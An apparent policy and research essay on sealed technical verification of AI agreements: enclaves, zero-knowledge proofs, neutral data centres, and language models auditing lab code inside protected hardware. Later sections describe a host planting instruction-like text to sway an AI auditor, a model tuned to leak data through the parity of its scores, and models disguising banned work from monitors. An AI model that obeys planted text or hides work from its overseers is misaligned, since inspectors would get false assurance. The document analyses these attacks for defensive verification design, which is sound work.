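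The two sides could lock away a fifth machine under both their seals. If they later disputed an answer, they could examine this machine instead of the one that read the lab's records. The inspector could then authenticate the equipment without exposing any secrets, because the fifth machine would never have read those records.

If the inspector supplies the machines, the host should choose at random which one runs. The host can then check for hidden transmitters or storage, and the inspector knows that the host had no chance to prepare the machine that runs. Whoever supplies the machines, random choice helps only if the examiners can recognise tampering, which remains difficult with modern chips.

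### Controlling updates

All this work applies to only one version of the program. Huawei maintained several versions of the same product and issued patches that changed large parts of them. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four British operators. An inspection agreement could avoid this by approving one version at a time and having the protected hardware release records only to a version that both sides have signed.

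The agreement should also cancel approval of old versions. Otherwise, a host could go back to a version with a known flaw and still present a valid fingerprint. Hugenroth and colleagues use a public log to record each build and any later notice withdrawing it. People can add entries to the log but cannot quietly delete them. Both governments could keep copies of such a log, so neither could approve a version in secret or deny having approved one.

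Urgent security fixes are harder to handle. If someone finds a flaw in the operating system beneath the inspection program, the host will want to fix it immediately because the flaw may expose its secrets. The inspector will worry that the fix weakens the test. The safest rule is to stop all queries until both sides have reviewed and compiled the new version. This protects the host's secrets but leaves a gap in inspections. As with revisions to a query, a dishonest host could stall, so the agreement would need a deadline for the review. The lab would also have to keep its records from the gap so the repaired program could check them later.

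## Running the software so that neither side can tamper or copy

Once both sides approve a version of the inspection program, someone has to run it. If the host owns the machine, it could interfere with the program and falsify the answer, and if the inspector owns it, the inspector could keep a copy of the lab's records. Researchers have proposed several solutions: hardware that keeps its owner out, a set of machines that check one another, a data centre that both sides guard, and cryptography that removes the need to trust anyone's machine.

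### A query inside protected hardware

Trusted execution environments, or enclaves, are the most developed option. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip's signing key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

*Double Blind Evals* describes how two organisations can use such a chip to run a program on data that they hide from each other. For the 10,000 GPU-hour query, the procedure would work like this:

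1. The host loads the program, along with an operating system that has no keyboard, screen or remote login. The chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the program holds in memory. Each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next layer before starting it.
2. The inspector asks for an attestation and sends a random number with the request. The chip signs a report containing that number, the fingerprints and a new public key created inside the enclave. The random number shows that the report is not a copy of an old one. The inspector compares the fingerprints with those from its own build of the software.
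3. The host sends in the job table through an encrypted channel tied to the new key. The program checks the table against the host's earlier commitment.
4. The program produces one of its four permitted words, and the enclave signs it. The host checks that nothing else is leaving and passes the word to the inspector. The machine then shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

The chipmaker supplies some of the lowest-level software in this stack, and nobody else can read or rebuild it. *Double Blind Evals* considers this tolerable because every customer gets the same version, so a machine's operator cannot use it to target one victim. That argument is less reassuring to a government that suspects the chipmaker of building a weakness into every chip.

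### The 2024 pilot with stand-in data

OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic tested this kind of procedure in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small experiment in which one organisation supplied an AI model and another supplied the data to test it on.

Each organisation set up a server for its own asset and added a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could then write the test code and try it out on the mocks. Staff at both organisations read the code and its attached rules, which covered the inputs, the conditions for running it and who would receive the output. After both had signed off, the model and the data were sent over encrypted channels to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, built from an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. The researcher who had started the test received the results,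 and the enclave shut down.

This design would hide the institute's data from Anthropic, and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from the institute. Both sides could see the code and the model's architecture. But the pilot used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The pilot tested whether two organisations could follow the procedure together, but provided little evidence about whether the hardware would resist an attack.

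The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. An inspection agreement could spread this effort over many runs by reusing the same query every quarter, but rival governments would examine the code far more slowly than the three cooperating organisations did.

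Participants said they would have liked a simple sign that the enclave was secure, like the padlock icon in a web browser. A government that had to act on the answer would probably want its own specialists to check the details behind the icon.

### A test with real secrets

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced that Google DeepMind and its partners were testing a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, against confidential questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a group that works on auditing AI companies, supplied one set from a reserve of prompts that no model had processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied another. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the responses,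 and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

Google was in a similar position to a host because it owned the model, the cloud and the service that signed and verified the attestation. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary. Replacing it with open-source code would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting everything. Outsiders also could not reproduce the operating system builds, because the inputs included private signing keys. These compromises may be acceptable when the main danger is that some test questions leak, but they would be much harder to accept in an inspection between rival states, where the machine's owner is the party under suspicion.

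*Double Blind Evals* cites an Nvidia figure of less than 5% for the extra computing and identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published several months before the Gemini test, concluded that the technique needed significant efficiency improvements before it would be viable for frontier models. The two assessments concern different scales, since the Gemini test used a single H100 and the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those chips could leak information about the model. The GPU-hour query avoids this problem because it would fit easily on one processor.

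Inspectors would sometimes need to look inside a model instead of just reading its replies. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, combines enclaves with a standard interface and a controlled exit. The interface would give evaluators measurements of a model's internal activity without revealing its parameters, and the exit would limit how much information anyone could extract. The proposal describes the enclaves as ready for production, but someone still has to build and test the interface. For records, sealed queries would similarly need a fixed list of the tables and files a program may read and a checkpoint for everything it sends out.

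### When the host owns the machine

Cloud customers use enclaves to protect their data from the company that rents them the machine. The protection depends on the machine's owner and the chip's manufacturer not working together. That is reasonable to assume in most commercial settings, but a government could order a domestic chipmaker to help it deceive an inspector.

The owner may be able to defeat an enclave without the manufacturer's help. Security researchers have done this on machines they could open and modify. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that Nvidia did not design the enclaves on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

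The host already knows what its records contain, so it would gain little by reading the enclave's memory unless the inspector's test was secret. But it would gain a lot by extracting the signing key, because it could then forge a "no" on an ordinary computer. If the inspector accepted signatures from any genuine chip of the right type, the host could use the key from a chip it had bought and taken apart elsewhere. The agreement should therefore name the exact chips that may answer queries, and inspectors should watch the host install them.

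Harack and colleagues suggest that such machines could answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, which would make it hard for the host to take a machine away and modify it unnoticed. But AI chips often break down, so a missed reply is weak evidence of tampering. Cameras and sensors for sound, heat and electrical power could help inspectors tell a breakdown from tampering.

The sensors create a new risk for the host, because someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it even when it is running in protected mode. Less detailed measurements would be safer, and the host should be able to inspect every sensor. With all these precautions, the inspector would rely on guards and cameras as much as on the chip.

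### Machines that check one another

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that researchers largely stop trying to build advanced chips that two rival states could both trust. Cankaya points to an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. The change added no circuits and was nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, each side therefore needs to trust only its own machine.

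The machines would stand in an "auditing environment", a guarded enclosure inside the host's data centre with no connection to other networks except a few controlled links. It might be as small as three server racks. The host, the inspector and a third party would each have a machine that they trusted, with different hardware and software from the others. An inspection would go as follows:

1. The inspector sends in the fingerprints of the records it wants to check.
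2. The host supplies the records.
3. Every machine receives the same records, checks them against the fingerprints and runs the agreed analysis.
4. The machines compare their answers.
5. If the answers agree, both sides receive the result. If they differ, nothing leaves the enclosure and the two sides investigate.

Neither the host nor the inspector has to trust the other's machines, but both have to trust the parts that carry data between the machines. Cankaya uses parts simple enough to inspect. Fibre-optic splitters, for example, copy a signal by dividing its light between two fibres. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores together, and an inspector can check the join with a microscope.

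#### Controlling what enters and leaves

The inspector's requests enter through a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The host also watches the line for light travelling in the wrong direction.

Answers need more protection, because the inspector's machine has read the host's secrets and could leak some of them through tiny variations in the timing or wavelength of its light pulses. The host therefore places its own equipment on the outgoing line. This equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes any hidden variations in the light. It also sends the answers in batches or at random times. The host can see everything that leaves, and a splitter returns a copy of each answer to the inspector's machine, which checks that the host has not altered it.

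As with two versions of a program, a machine could still leak one bit by disagreeing on purpose, so Cankaya would also limit the number of faults. The limit would have to be low, because even a few leaked bits could matter when the machines handle model weights and customers' data.

#### Using powerful chips that nobody trusts

Small, simple machines are easier to secure but too slow to run a large AI model. Cankaya proposes having a small trusted machine send work to a powerful untrusted one and check the result.

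Suppose the host claims that a model produced a certain output. The trusted machine sends the powerful one the model and the inputs but withholds the claimed output, so a sabotaged chip could not simply return it. The trusted machine then compares the result with the host's claim.

The comparison requires results that match exactly. This is easy for the GPU-hour query, because any working computer will get the same answer from such a short calculation. AI chips are less consistent because they add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the small rounding differences can change a model's output. Cankaya would have the host record the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chip processed together, so that another machine could reproduce the rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a 4-billion-parameter model, but has not yet made the software efficient.

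#### What remains to be built

The auditing environment does not have to be impossible to attack. Cankaya assumes that a cheating government would want to stay hidden, so a single failed attempt could be very damaging to it. The government could practise on a replica, but it would have to defeat several different machines at the same time, every time it attacked.

Nobody has built the full system, and Cankaya describes the paper as a working draft. The paper leaves open how to install each side's machines securely, how to power them without creating another route for leaks, and which device should feed in the data before the splitters copy it. Like nuclear inspectors, the inspector also could not take its machine home to check for tampering once the machine had read the lab's records.

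The closest precedent Cankaya found is TrustGuard, a small device that checks a processor's work before releasing any output. Its prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that engineers could plausibly prove the design correct. But TrustGuard depends on everyone trusting the device, whereas rival states would need several such devices that check one another.

Cankaya wants the whole monitoring system, including the equipment that records data-centre traffic, to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets for making the system acceptable, not estimates of its cost.

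### A data centre that both sides guard

Harack and colleagues instead propose running the program in a neutral data centre controlled by a third country or an international institution. The host and the inspector would both check the centre's construction and equipment and monitor it continuously, and both would have to agree before anything entered or left.

The host would send its committed records, encrypted, to the neutral site. Enclaves there would decrypt and check the records, then run the agreed program on them. The centre would delete the records afterwards.

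This arrangement still relies on enclaves but addresses their main weakness. The host cannot easily open a machine that sits in another country under the inspector's cameras. The inspector cannot easily open it either, which gives the host's secrets some protection.

The centre's location would be difficult to negotiate, because a country can always seize a building on its own territory. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the centre's memory if someone attacked it. They also see advantages in having several centres in different countries, because the two sides could repeat a disputed check elsewhere and no country could demand concessions by threatening to close the only site.

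#### Should the records leave the lab?

A neutral centre requires the lab to send its most valuable records abroad. Cankaya's design does not let confidential data leave the monitored site, even when encrypted. A lab might prefer this because an adversary who copied an encrypted file could keep it until someone found a way to read it.

There is also a good argument for a central site, because securing one or two specialised buildings should be easier than securing an auditing enclosure at every lab. Cankaya acknowledges that each extra enclosure is another place where secrets could leak. The better choice may depend on how much data a query needs. If the security fails, a job table sent abroad exposes relatively little, but a complete code repository could expose years of work.

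Harack and colleagues also consider a much larger scheme, in which countries move some of their AI development to neutral centres. The records would then be in the same building as the program that checks them, and a country that left the agreement would risk losing its chips there. The scheme would make research easier to monitor, but governments would have to give up control of a resource they increasingly regard as strategic.

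#### Security against states

Harack and colleagues say construction could begin immediately, but some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They write that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and that making one that secure would take years of intense work.

Isolating the centre also conflicts with overseeing it. Cutting it off from all outside networks would make records harder to steal, but the cameras and sensors must be able to report tampering. A wired connection that carried only a few permitted signals could solve this, although both sides would have to make sure nobody used it for anything else. Harack and colleagues call the feasibility of neutral centres "a major crux for the future of AI verification".

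### Proofs that need no trusted machine

With a zero-knowledge proof, the host can run the query on its own machine without supervision. Cankaya gives the general form of the statement that the host would prove:

"I know a w such that C(x, w) = y"

For the GPU-hour query, w is the secret job table, x is the fingerprint the host handed over earlier, and y is the answer. C is a public program that recomputes the table's fingerprint, compares it with x and applies the rule. If the proof is valid, the inspector knows that a table with the right fingerprint gives that answer. The host could not produce a valid proof of a false answer even by tampering with the hardware, unless the mathematics or the checking software had a flaw.

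This method can in principle handle any program with a fixed limit on its number of steps, including filters, counts, sums and thresholds over a table. Proofs can also cover facts about software, as in Ron and Monperrus's zero-knowledge compilation, which was nearly 9,000 times slower than ordinary compiling.

Such a slowdown might be acceptable for a small query. Suppose an ordinary computer needs one second to fingerprint the quarter's job table and apply the GPU-hour rule. A proof 9,000 times slower would take two and a half hours, which is reasonable for a quarterly inspection. The real figure would depend on the proof system and how efficiently it could recompute the fingerprint.

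#### The cost of proving what an AI model did

Proofs about AI models require much more computation. Cankaya cites two measurements. ZKML, which runs on ordinary processors, took about an hour on 128 cores and used a terabyte of memory to produce a proof for a model with 81 million parameters. zkLLM, which runs on graphics chips, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words).

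Running the model normally is far cheaper. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each token, so the total is:

2 × 13 billion × 2,048 ≈ 5.3 × 10^13 operations

An A100 at 40% of its top speed could do this in a little under half a second. The proof therefore takes almost 2,000 times as long as the computation.

Even so, proving a full review of a lab's code would not be impossibly expensive. Suppose a lab has ten million lines of code, with ten tokens per line. A model reading them in blocks of 2,048 tokens would need about 49,000 passes. At 803 seconds per pass, the proofs would take about 10,900 GPU-hours, or roughly $22,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. But a 13-billion-parameter model reading isolated blocks would probably miss a banned method spread across several files. A useful review would need a larger model, much longer blocks and time to reason about the code.

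In the zkLLM experiments, proving time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. Cankaya calculates from this that a proof for a model 100 times larger would take only ten times as long, or 8,030 GPU-seconds, though such a model would be far larger than any the zkLLM researchers tested. Special-purpose hardware could also shorten proving time. A 2025 survey of 25 open-source proof systems, also cited by Cankaya, pointed to designs that cut it by a factor of 10 to 100.

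#### Where proofs fall short

Researchers disagree about how soon these proofs will be useful. Harack and colleagues considered them impractical at scale in 2025 and doubted that they could answer most questions about AI rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls them promising for evaluations and for proving how a lab trained a model. Cankaya is also fairly optimistic, mainly because an inspector could ask for proofs of a small random sample instead of every computation. Harack and colleagues' doubts are most convincing for rules that require judging meaning, and apply much less to a rule about the size of a job.

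Rounding is a problem here too. Proof systems work with whole numbers and have to imitate the arithmetic of AI chips, so the model in the proof may give slightly different outputs from the one the lab ran. Reproducing the exact rounding inside a proof remains an open problem.

Most of these systems also hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, such as the number of layers. This is a serious problem if the query concerns the lab's own model, whose architecture may be one of its main secrets, but not if the reviewing model is already public. Guo and colleagues found a way to hide the architecture of convolutional networks, which are mostly used to analyse images, but their method still reveals the model's approximate size.

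The host has to run the inspector's test to produce the proof, so an ordinary zero-knowledge proof cannot keep the test secret from the host. Some proof systems also begin with a setup step that uses secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Rival states would probably choose a system without this step, although its proofs are larger.

### Computing on records that stay split

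Secure multi-party computation, the technique used in the Estonian tax trial, also works without a shared machine. In the classic example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without revealing how much money they have. In an inspection, the host could contribute the job table and the inspector a secret number, such as the job size it wanted to look for. Their computers would exchange encrypted or split data and produce only the answer.

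Processing a million job records would take about five hours at the speed the Estonian researchers estimated for their prototype. But the prototype relied on honest servers, which neither side could take for granted in an arms control inspection. Methods that detect a cheating server need extra computation and communication. The computers would also have to check the table against its commitment, because otherwise the host could enter a false table.

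This technique is poorly suited to large AI models, because one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens involves about 27 trillion multiplications of hidden numbers. The computers can group many of these together, but the communication would still be a serious burden.

### Matching the method to the query

For a simple count or threshold, a zero-knowledge proof seems the best choice. It requires no new building, guards or foreign machines inside the lab. It needs a lot of computation per operation, but this matters little when the program is small. An enclave would be faster and could serve as a temporary measure, especially between countries that trust the same chipmaker.

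For now, a large language model that reads code would need one of the physical arrangements. A lab that refuses to let its code leave the site would prefer the auditing environment, while an inspector who does not trust a building on the host's territory would prefer the neutral centre. The two sides could also run an important query by two different methods, so that a host would have to defeat both to falsify the answer. A mismatch between the results would show that something had gone wrong. But each method that reads the records gives the inspector another opportunity to steal them.

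| Method | Whom the inspector must trust | Whom the host must trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on the host's machine | The chipmaker, and whoever guards the machine against physical attack | The chipmaker | Under 5% extra computing, plus staff time for code review | Tested with a commercial model in 2026, but not secure against a state that owns the machine |
| Cross-checked machines | Its own machine, the optical parts and the guards | Its own machine, the optical parts and the guards | At least three sets of machines at each site; the target for the whole monitoring system is under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware | A working draft; many of the parts exist |
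| Neutral data centre | The chipmakers, the joint guards and the country where it stands | The same, and the encryption that protects records in transit | A specialised building with permanent monitoring | Not built; security against states would take years |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and its own checking software | The mathematics and its own proving software | 803 GPU-seconds for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model; much less for a small query | Plausible now for simple rules, but not for large AI reviewers |
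| Multi-party computation | The mathematics and its own server; with three servers, that the others do not collude | The same | About five hours for a million records at the Estonian prototype's estimated speed, and more with protection against cheating | Used on real tax records in Estonia, but not between rival states |

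## Language models as sealed auditors of code and logs

A fixed script can add up the GPU-hours in a job table, but it cannot determine what a piece of code is for. Suppose a lab's repository contains a loop that trains a hundred small models with slightly different settings. An engineer might use it to adapt an existing product for a customer, or a researcher might use the same loop to look for a better way to train the next large model. The evidence of its purpose is in the comments, the experiment notes and what the team did with the results. A person who read all of these could usually work out what the loop was for, and a language model might be able to as well.

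Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a zero-knowledge proof needs an exact statement to prove, and that properties such as "contains no unsafe dependencies" are too open-ended to state exactly. Remote attestation identifies a hidden program but does not show whether it is safe. Several researchers have therefore proposed putting a language model inside the sealed environment, where it would read the private files and release only its verdict.

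Scher's AI-assisted code review is one such proposal. Programmers already use AI tools such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot to look for bugs, and Scher thinks developers could adapt some of them to look for banned research. People would step in only when the software flagged something. Scher named two difficulties, confirming that the right review takes place and making the reviewing AI reliable, and researchers have made more progress on the first.

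### An agreed model and an agreed prompt

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) described an early form of the idea. Two parties agree on a model, a prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and database but cannot change anything, and it may output only "YES" or "NO". It must keep no memory of what it read.

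Shumailov and colleagues concede that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. In their example prompt, the model must judge whether the company stores data in a way that would "endanger the customer", and nobody can prove that a model applied such a phrase correctly.

They also asked a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to check whether a colouring of a network gave every pair of connected points different colours. It was right only 35% of the time, but it wrote a correct program to do the check more often than that. Today's models are much stronger, but it still makes sense to leave exact work like this to scripts. Under the 10,000 GPU-hour rule, for example, a model could judge which jobs belong to the same training run, and a short script that both sides had read could add up their hours.

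### How Agentic Witnessing works

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype for checking whether the code behind a scientific paper does what the paper claims. Rowstron works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research for the British government. The system has three software agents:

- The verifier acts for the inspector and runs on the inspector's machine. It breaks a broad question into a series of true-or-false questions.
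- The prover acts for the host and runs on the host's machine. It holds the files and supplies them on request.
- The auditor runs inside protected hardware and uses a language model to examine the files. Both sides can read its source code.

An audit goes as follows:

1. The prover sets the limits. In Rowstron's example, the verifier may ask 40 questions in a session, and the auditor may make 50 requests to the prover for each question.
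2. The prover takes a fingerprint of every file and gives the auditor a signed list of them.
3. The verifier sends a question. To answer it, the auditor can list the files, read a file or search the repository.
4. The auditor takes its own fingerprint of each file it receives. If this differs from the one on the list, the audit stops.
5. The auditor answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A fixed filter blocks anything else.
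6. The prover signs the answer and the record of the exchange, and the auditor sends the verifier a signed certificate.

The verifier uses each answer to choose its next question and writes an overall verdict at the end. It never receives the reasons for an answer. In one verdict it described a project's build files as "package.json, setup.py, or similar", presumably because it had been told that such a file existed but not which one.

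The prover and the auditor each keep a running fingerprint of their conversation:

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, aᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the auditor's latest request, aᵢ is the prover's reply, and Hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of everything before them. The starting value, H₀, covers the list of files and the agreed limits. Changing any message would change every later fingerprint, so neither side can rewrite the conversation after both have signed it.

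At the end, the auditor writes a full log, including its reasoning, and encrypts it with the host's key. Both sides receive a copy, but only the host can open it. The host could later use the log in court to show what it disclosed and how the auditor reached its conclusions. With the limit on questions, the inspector could extract at most about 80 bits per session.

This design addresses much of Scher's concern about confirming that the review took place, because the certificate links each answer to a particular auditor program, set of files and question. Rowstron used two mathematical checking tools to test the protocol for flaws, such as ways to forge a certificate. Those tests did not cover whether the auditor interprets the files correctly.

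The auditor reads only the files it asks for, and it often finds them with a search tool that the host runs. The host could leave incriminating files out of the search results. Rowstron points out that the auditor could notice this if it later opened a file that an earlier search should have found, but it might never open that file.

### The test on 21 codebases

Rowstron chose 21 computer science papers with published code and treated the code as private. The verifier had to answer five questions about each:

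1. Does the code implement what the paper describes?
2. Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code?
3. Does the code seem complete, and is there evidence that it works?
4. Is it of production quality or prototype quality?
5. Does it implement its cryptography correctly?

The auditor used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Audits took from about 20 to 85 minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for the model. On average, the verifier asked 38 questions per audit, and the auditor made 16 requests to answer each one. Seven audits used more than 40 questions, so a limit of 40 per audit would have cut them short.

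The verifier found that the code implemented the paper in 18 cases, partly implemented it in two and did not implement it in one. Rowstron looked at the unexpected answers and thought they seemed correct. One project, for example, lacked the changes to the Linux operating system that its paper described. Another failed the question about results because its experiment scripts were missing, but its paper had directed readers to a different branch of the repository to find them. An honest AI lab could fail in the same way by handing over the wrong version of its code.

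As a control, Rowstron repeated the audits but gave the verifier a wrong paper, chosen at random from the same 21. The answers to the first two questions were now "no" for every codebase. This is good evidence that the system does not simply confirm whatever description it receives. But noticing that a paper and a codebase have nothing in common is much easier than finding one forbidden method in code that otherwise matches its description.

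Rowstron's audit of the prototype itself was a harder test. A draft of the paper described limits on the number of questions before Rowstron had added them to the code, and the audit reported them missing.

### What the prototype left out

Rowstron emulated the protected hardware because the computer's processor lacked the necessary security features. The auditor also sent the contents of the files it read to Google's model over the internet, using an access key that the host would supply. This is harmless when the code is already published, but an AI lab might have to send its most valuable methods to a competitor.

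Rowstron expects AI companies to offer their best models inside protected hardware, which would solve this problem. Google DeepMind's double-blind test already ran a commercial model that way. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) used a similar arrangement to audit code. In a very small test, its prototype found two security flaws in a toy web server without revealing the code to the server's users.

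Rowstron used Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, to check the verdicts rather than checking every statement by hand. With full access to the papers and code, the tool answered the same questions and compared its answers with the verdicts. Its answers matched all of those for the first two questions but differed at least partly from 11 of the 63 for the other three. This check is useful but not fully independent, because both systems relied on Google's models and could make the same mistakes.

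In one disagreement, over a project called StreamBox, Gemini CLI found that the source files were empty skeletons. The original audit had correctly concluded that the code did not implement the paper, but it also judged the code complete and of prototype quality. The auditor keeps no memory between questions, so it answered the later ones without using what it had found for the first.

### Answers that changed between runs

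The third, fourth and fifth questions do not mention the paper, so giving the verifier a wrong paper should not have changed the answers. Yet 18 of those 63 answers (29%) changed between the two runs. Rowstron describes this as less than 20% of the answers, which is true only as a share of all 105 (17%). That total includes the 42 answers about whether the paper and code match, most of which were supposed to change.

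Rowstron calls these three questions subjective and thinks most of the changed answers were borderline. This is plausible for the question about code quality, where only four answers changed. But the question about cryptography had the most changes, eight, and whether code implements cryptography correctly is largely a matter of fact. Five of the eight switched between "yes" and "no", and the other three changed to "not applicable".

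Rowstron advises people to read the whole verdict and not rely on one word, but a sealed inspection is meant to produce only one word. If inspections under a treaty used a question whose answers were this unstable, a lab could pass one quarter and fail the next without changing any of its files.

Asking the model the same question several times and taking the majority answer would reduce errors. If each run had roughly an 18% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, two runs would disagree about 29% of the time, and a majority vote of five would be wrong only about 4% of the time. Voting does not correct a mistake that the model makes every time, such as misreading an unusual file format.

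### How much the models miss

The best evidence on how well models judge research code comes from Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*. They collected 92 real cases in which a paper's code did not match its description, and created 543 artificial ones by editing code. They asked 22 models to list the mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones.

The models did worst when the paper left out something important in the code. This mismatch matters most in an inspection, because a lab doing banned research would leave it out of its declarations. The models also did worse on longer inputs, and most of the leading models did worse on the newest papers. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suspect that models benefit from having been trained on older papers and code. Models would not have been trained on a rival lab's private code.

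When the models did report a mismatch, they were usually right. In a sample of reports that did not match any known case, 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's were correct. Baumgärtner and Gurevych point out that a person can check a false alarm, but missed mismatches "silently provide false assurance".

Dividing the same task among several agents has improved these results considerably. In *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one group of agents looks in the code for each claim made by the paper under review, while another looks in the paper for each important feature of the code. The agents then discuss doubtful cases and discard trivial ones. GPT-5.4 working alone found 58.7% of the real mismatches. The agents together found 80.4%, and 93.7% of their reports were correct. Newer models would probably do better.

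Checking a whole lab would be a much larger task. The typical paper and codebase in the SciCoQA collection come to about 57,000 tokens, while a lab with ten million lines of code might have 100 million. False alarms would also add up. In 20 recent codebases, Liu and colleagues' system reported 45 real mismatches and three false ones. At that rate, a lab with 1,000 similar projects would get 150 false alarms, far too many for a single answer covering the whole lab. The system would work better for choosing which projects to inspect more closely.

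A large amount of code also helps the inspector, because a research project usually leaves more than one trace. If a model had a 47% chance of noticing each of five traces, and the chances were independent, it would notice at least one about 96% of the time. But the chances probably wouldn't be independent, because a host that found a way to disguise one trace would probably use it on all five.

In these tests, models compare code with a description, whereas enforcing a research ban would require a model to decide whether a method is new or advances the most capable models. Scher also suggests that labs register their research plans in advance. A model could then look for code that isn't covered by any plan, which is closer to the task researchers have tested.

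#### Reading the logs of AI agents

Rowstron tested the approach only on code but expects it to work on documents and other data too. For logs, Scher proposes running automated classifiers on everything AI models read and write on monitored chips, to catch models that are planning or coding banned experiments. Many AI companies already scan their models' conversations for prohibited uses. Scher thinks companies could fairly easily add AI research to the list, but would find it hard to prove to outsiders that the scan covers everything. Users or the models themselves could also disguise banned work as permitted work.

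### Text planted to sway the auditor

A language model receives its instructions and the files it examines as text, and it can mistake one for the other. A host could exploit this by adding a comment or document that reads like an instruction to pass the audit. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Rowstron sees no way to keep such text from the auditor without making the audit worse, since the auditor has to read the files to judge them. Deleting all comments first, for instance, would remove some of the best evidence of what the code is for.

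Rowstron relies mainly on deterrence. The host must finalize its files before the audit, so it cannot adapt planted text to the questions. Any planted text that the auditor reads becomes part of the record that the host has to sign. The text might still produce a false answer, but the signed record would contain evidence of how it did so. The inspector can also ask the auditor whether the files contain such text.

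This might deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it is a much weaker deterrent between rival states. Only the host can open the full record, an inspector who has received a reassuring answer has little reason to ask for it, and no court could force a foreign government to decrypt it. Governments could strengthen the deterrent by giving a neutral body part of the decryption key, or by agreeing to open a few randomly chosen records.

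Asking the auditor about planted text would also work badly at an AI lab. Labs' repositories contain instructions for their coding agents, and their safety teams keep collections of hostile prompts for testing models. The auditor might therefore answer "true" for an honest lab, and a dishonest lab could claim that its planted text was part of a safety test.

A host can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. It might give its functions innocent-sounding names, write misleading documentation or spread a method across many files, and the signed record would show only ordinary code. Breckenridge and colleagues tested a related trick on a model that rated people's knowledge of a type of product from their shopping records. Spending a modest sum on extra purchases noticeably changed the rating, even though every record was genuine. The researchers left tests on code audits to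 future work, and Allen and colleagues list how reliable such audits are against deliberately deceptive code as an open question.

Some checks do not rely on descriptions in the files. Rowstron suggests letting the auditor run the code, because a comment cannot change what a program does. Imamura would combine AI review with methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to see whether it behaves incorrectly. These methods can show what the code does, but someone still has to judge whether the agreement allows it.

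### Who supplies the model

In Rowstron's prototype, the host chooses the model and supplies the key for it. An AI lab acting as host could choose a model it had trained itself, which no inspector would accept. A model from another company in the same country would not be much better if the government wanted the lab to pass.

The host would worry that a model could leak secrets through its choice of permitted answers, as a dishonest script could. Breckenridge and colleagues describe a model tuned to give men even scores and women odd ones, each within a point of an honest score. They found that requiring every answer to be plausible greatly limited this attack, but that models allowed to give longer answers would be more vulnerable.

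If the model's weights were public, both sides could hold identical copies. According to *IMMACULATE* (2026), re-running a public model is a straightforward way to check its answers but does not suit proprietary models. In a sealed inspection, the second run would also need the host's secret files, so it would have to happen inside the protected environment.

Matching copies show that nobody has swapped the model, but its developer could still have trained it to overlook certain code, and every copy would have the same hidden flaw. Shumailov and colleagues note that people can also use their own copy of an open model to prepare inputs that fool it. To make this harder, the two sides could approve several models and choose one at random after the host has committed its records.

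Inspectors would lose some capability by using an open model, though less than they would have a year ago. Most of the open models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested found less than a quarter of the mismatches. In later tests by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, found 52% of the real mismatches on its own, compared with 59% for GPT-5.4.

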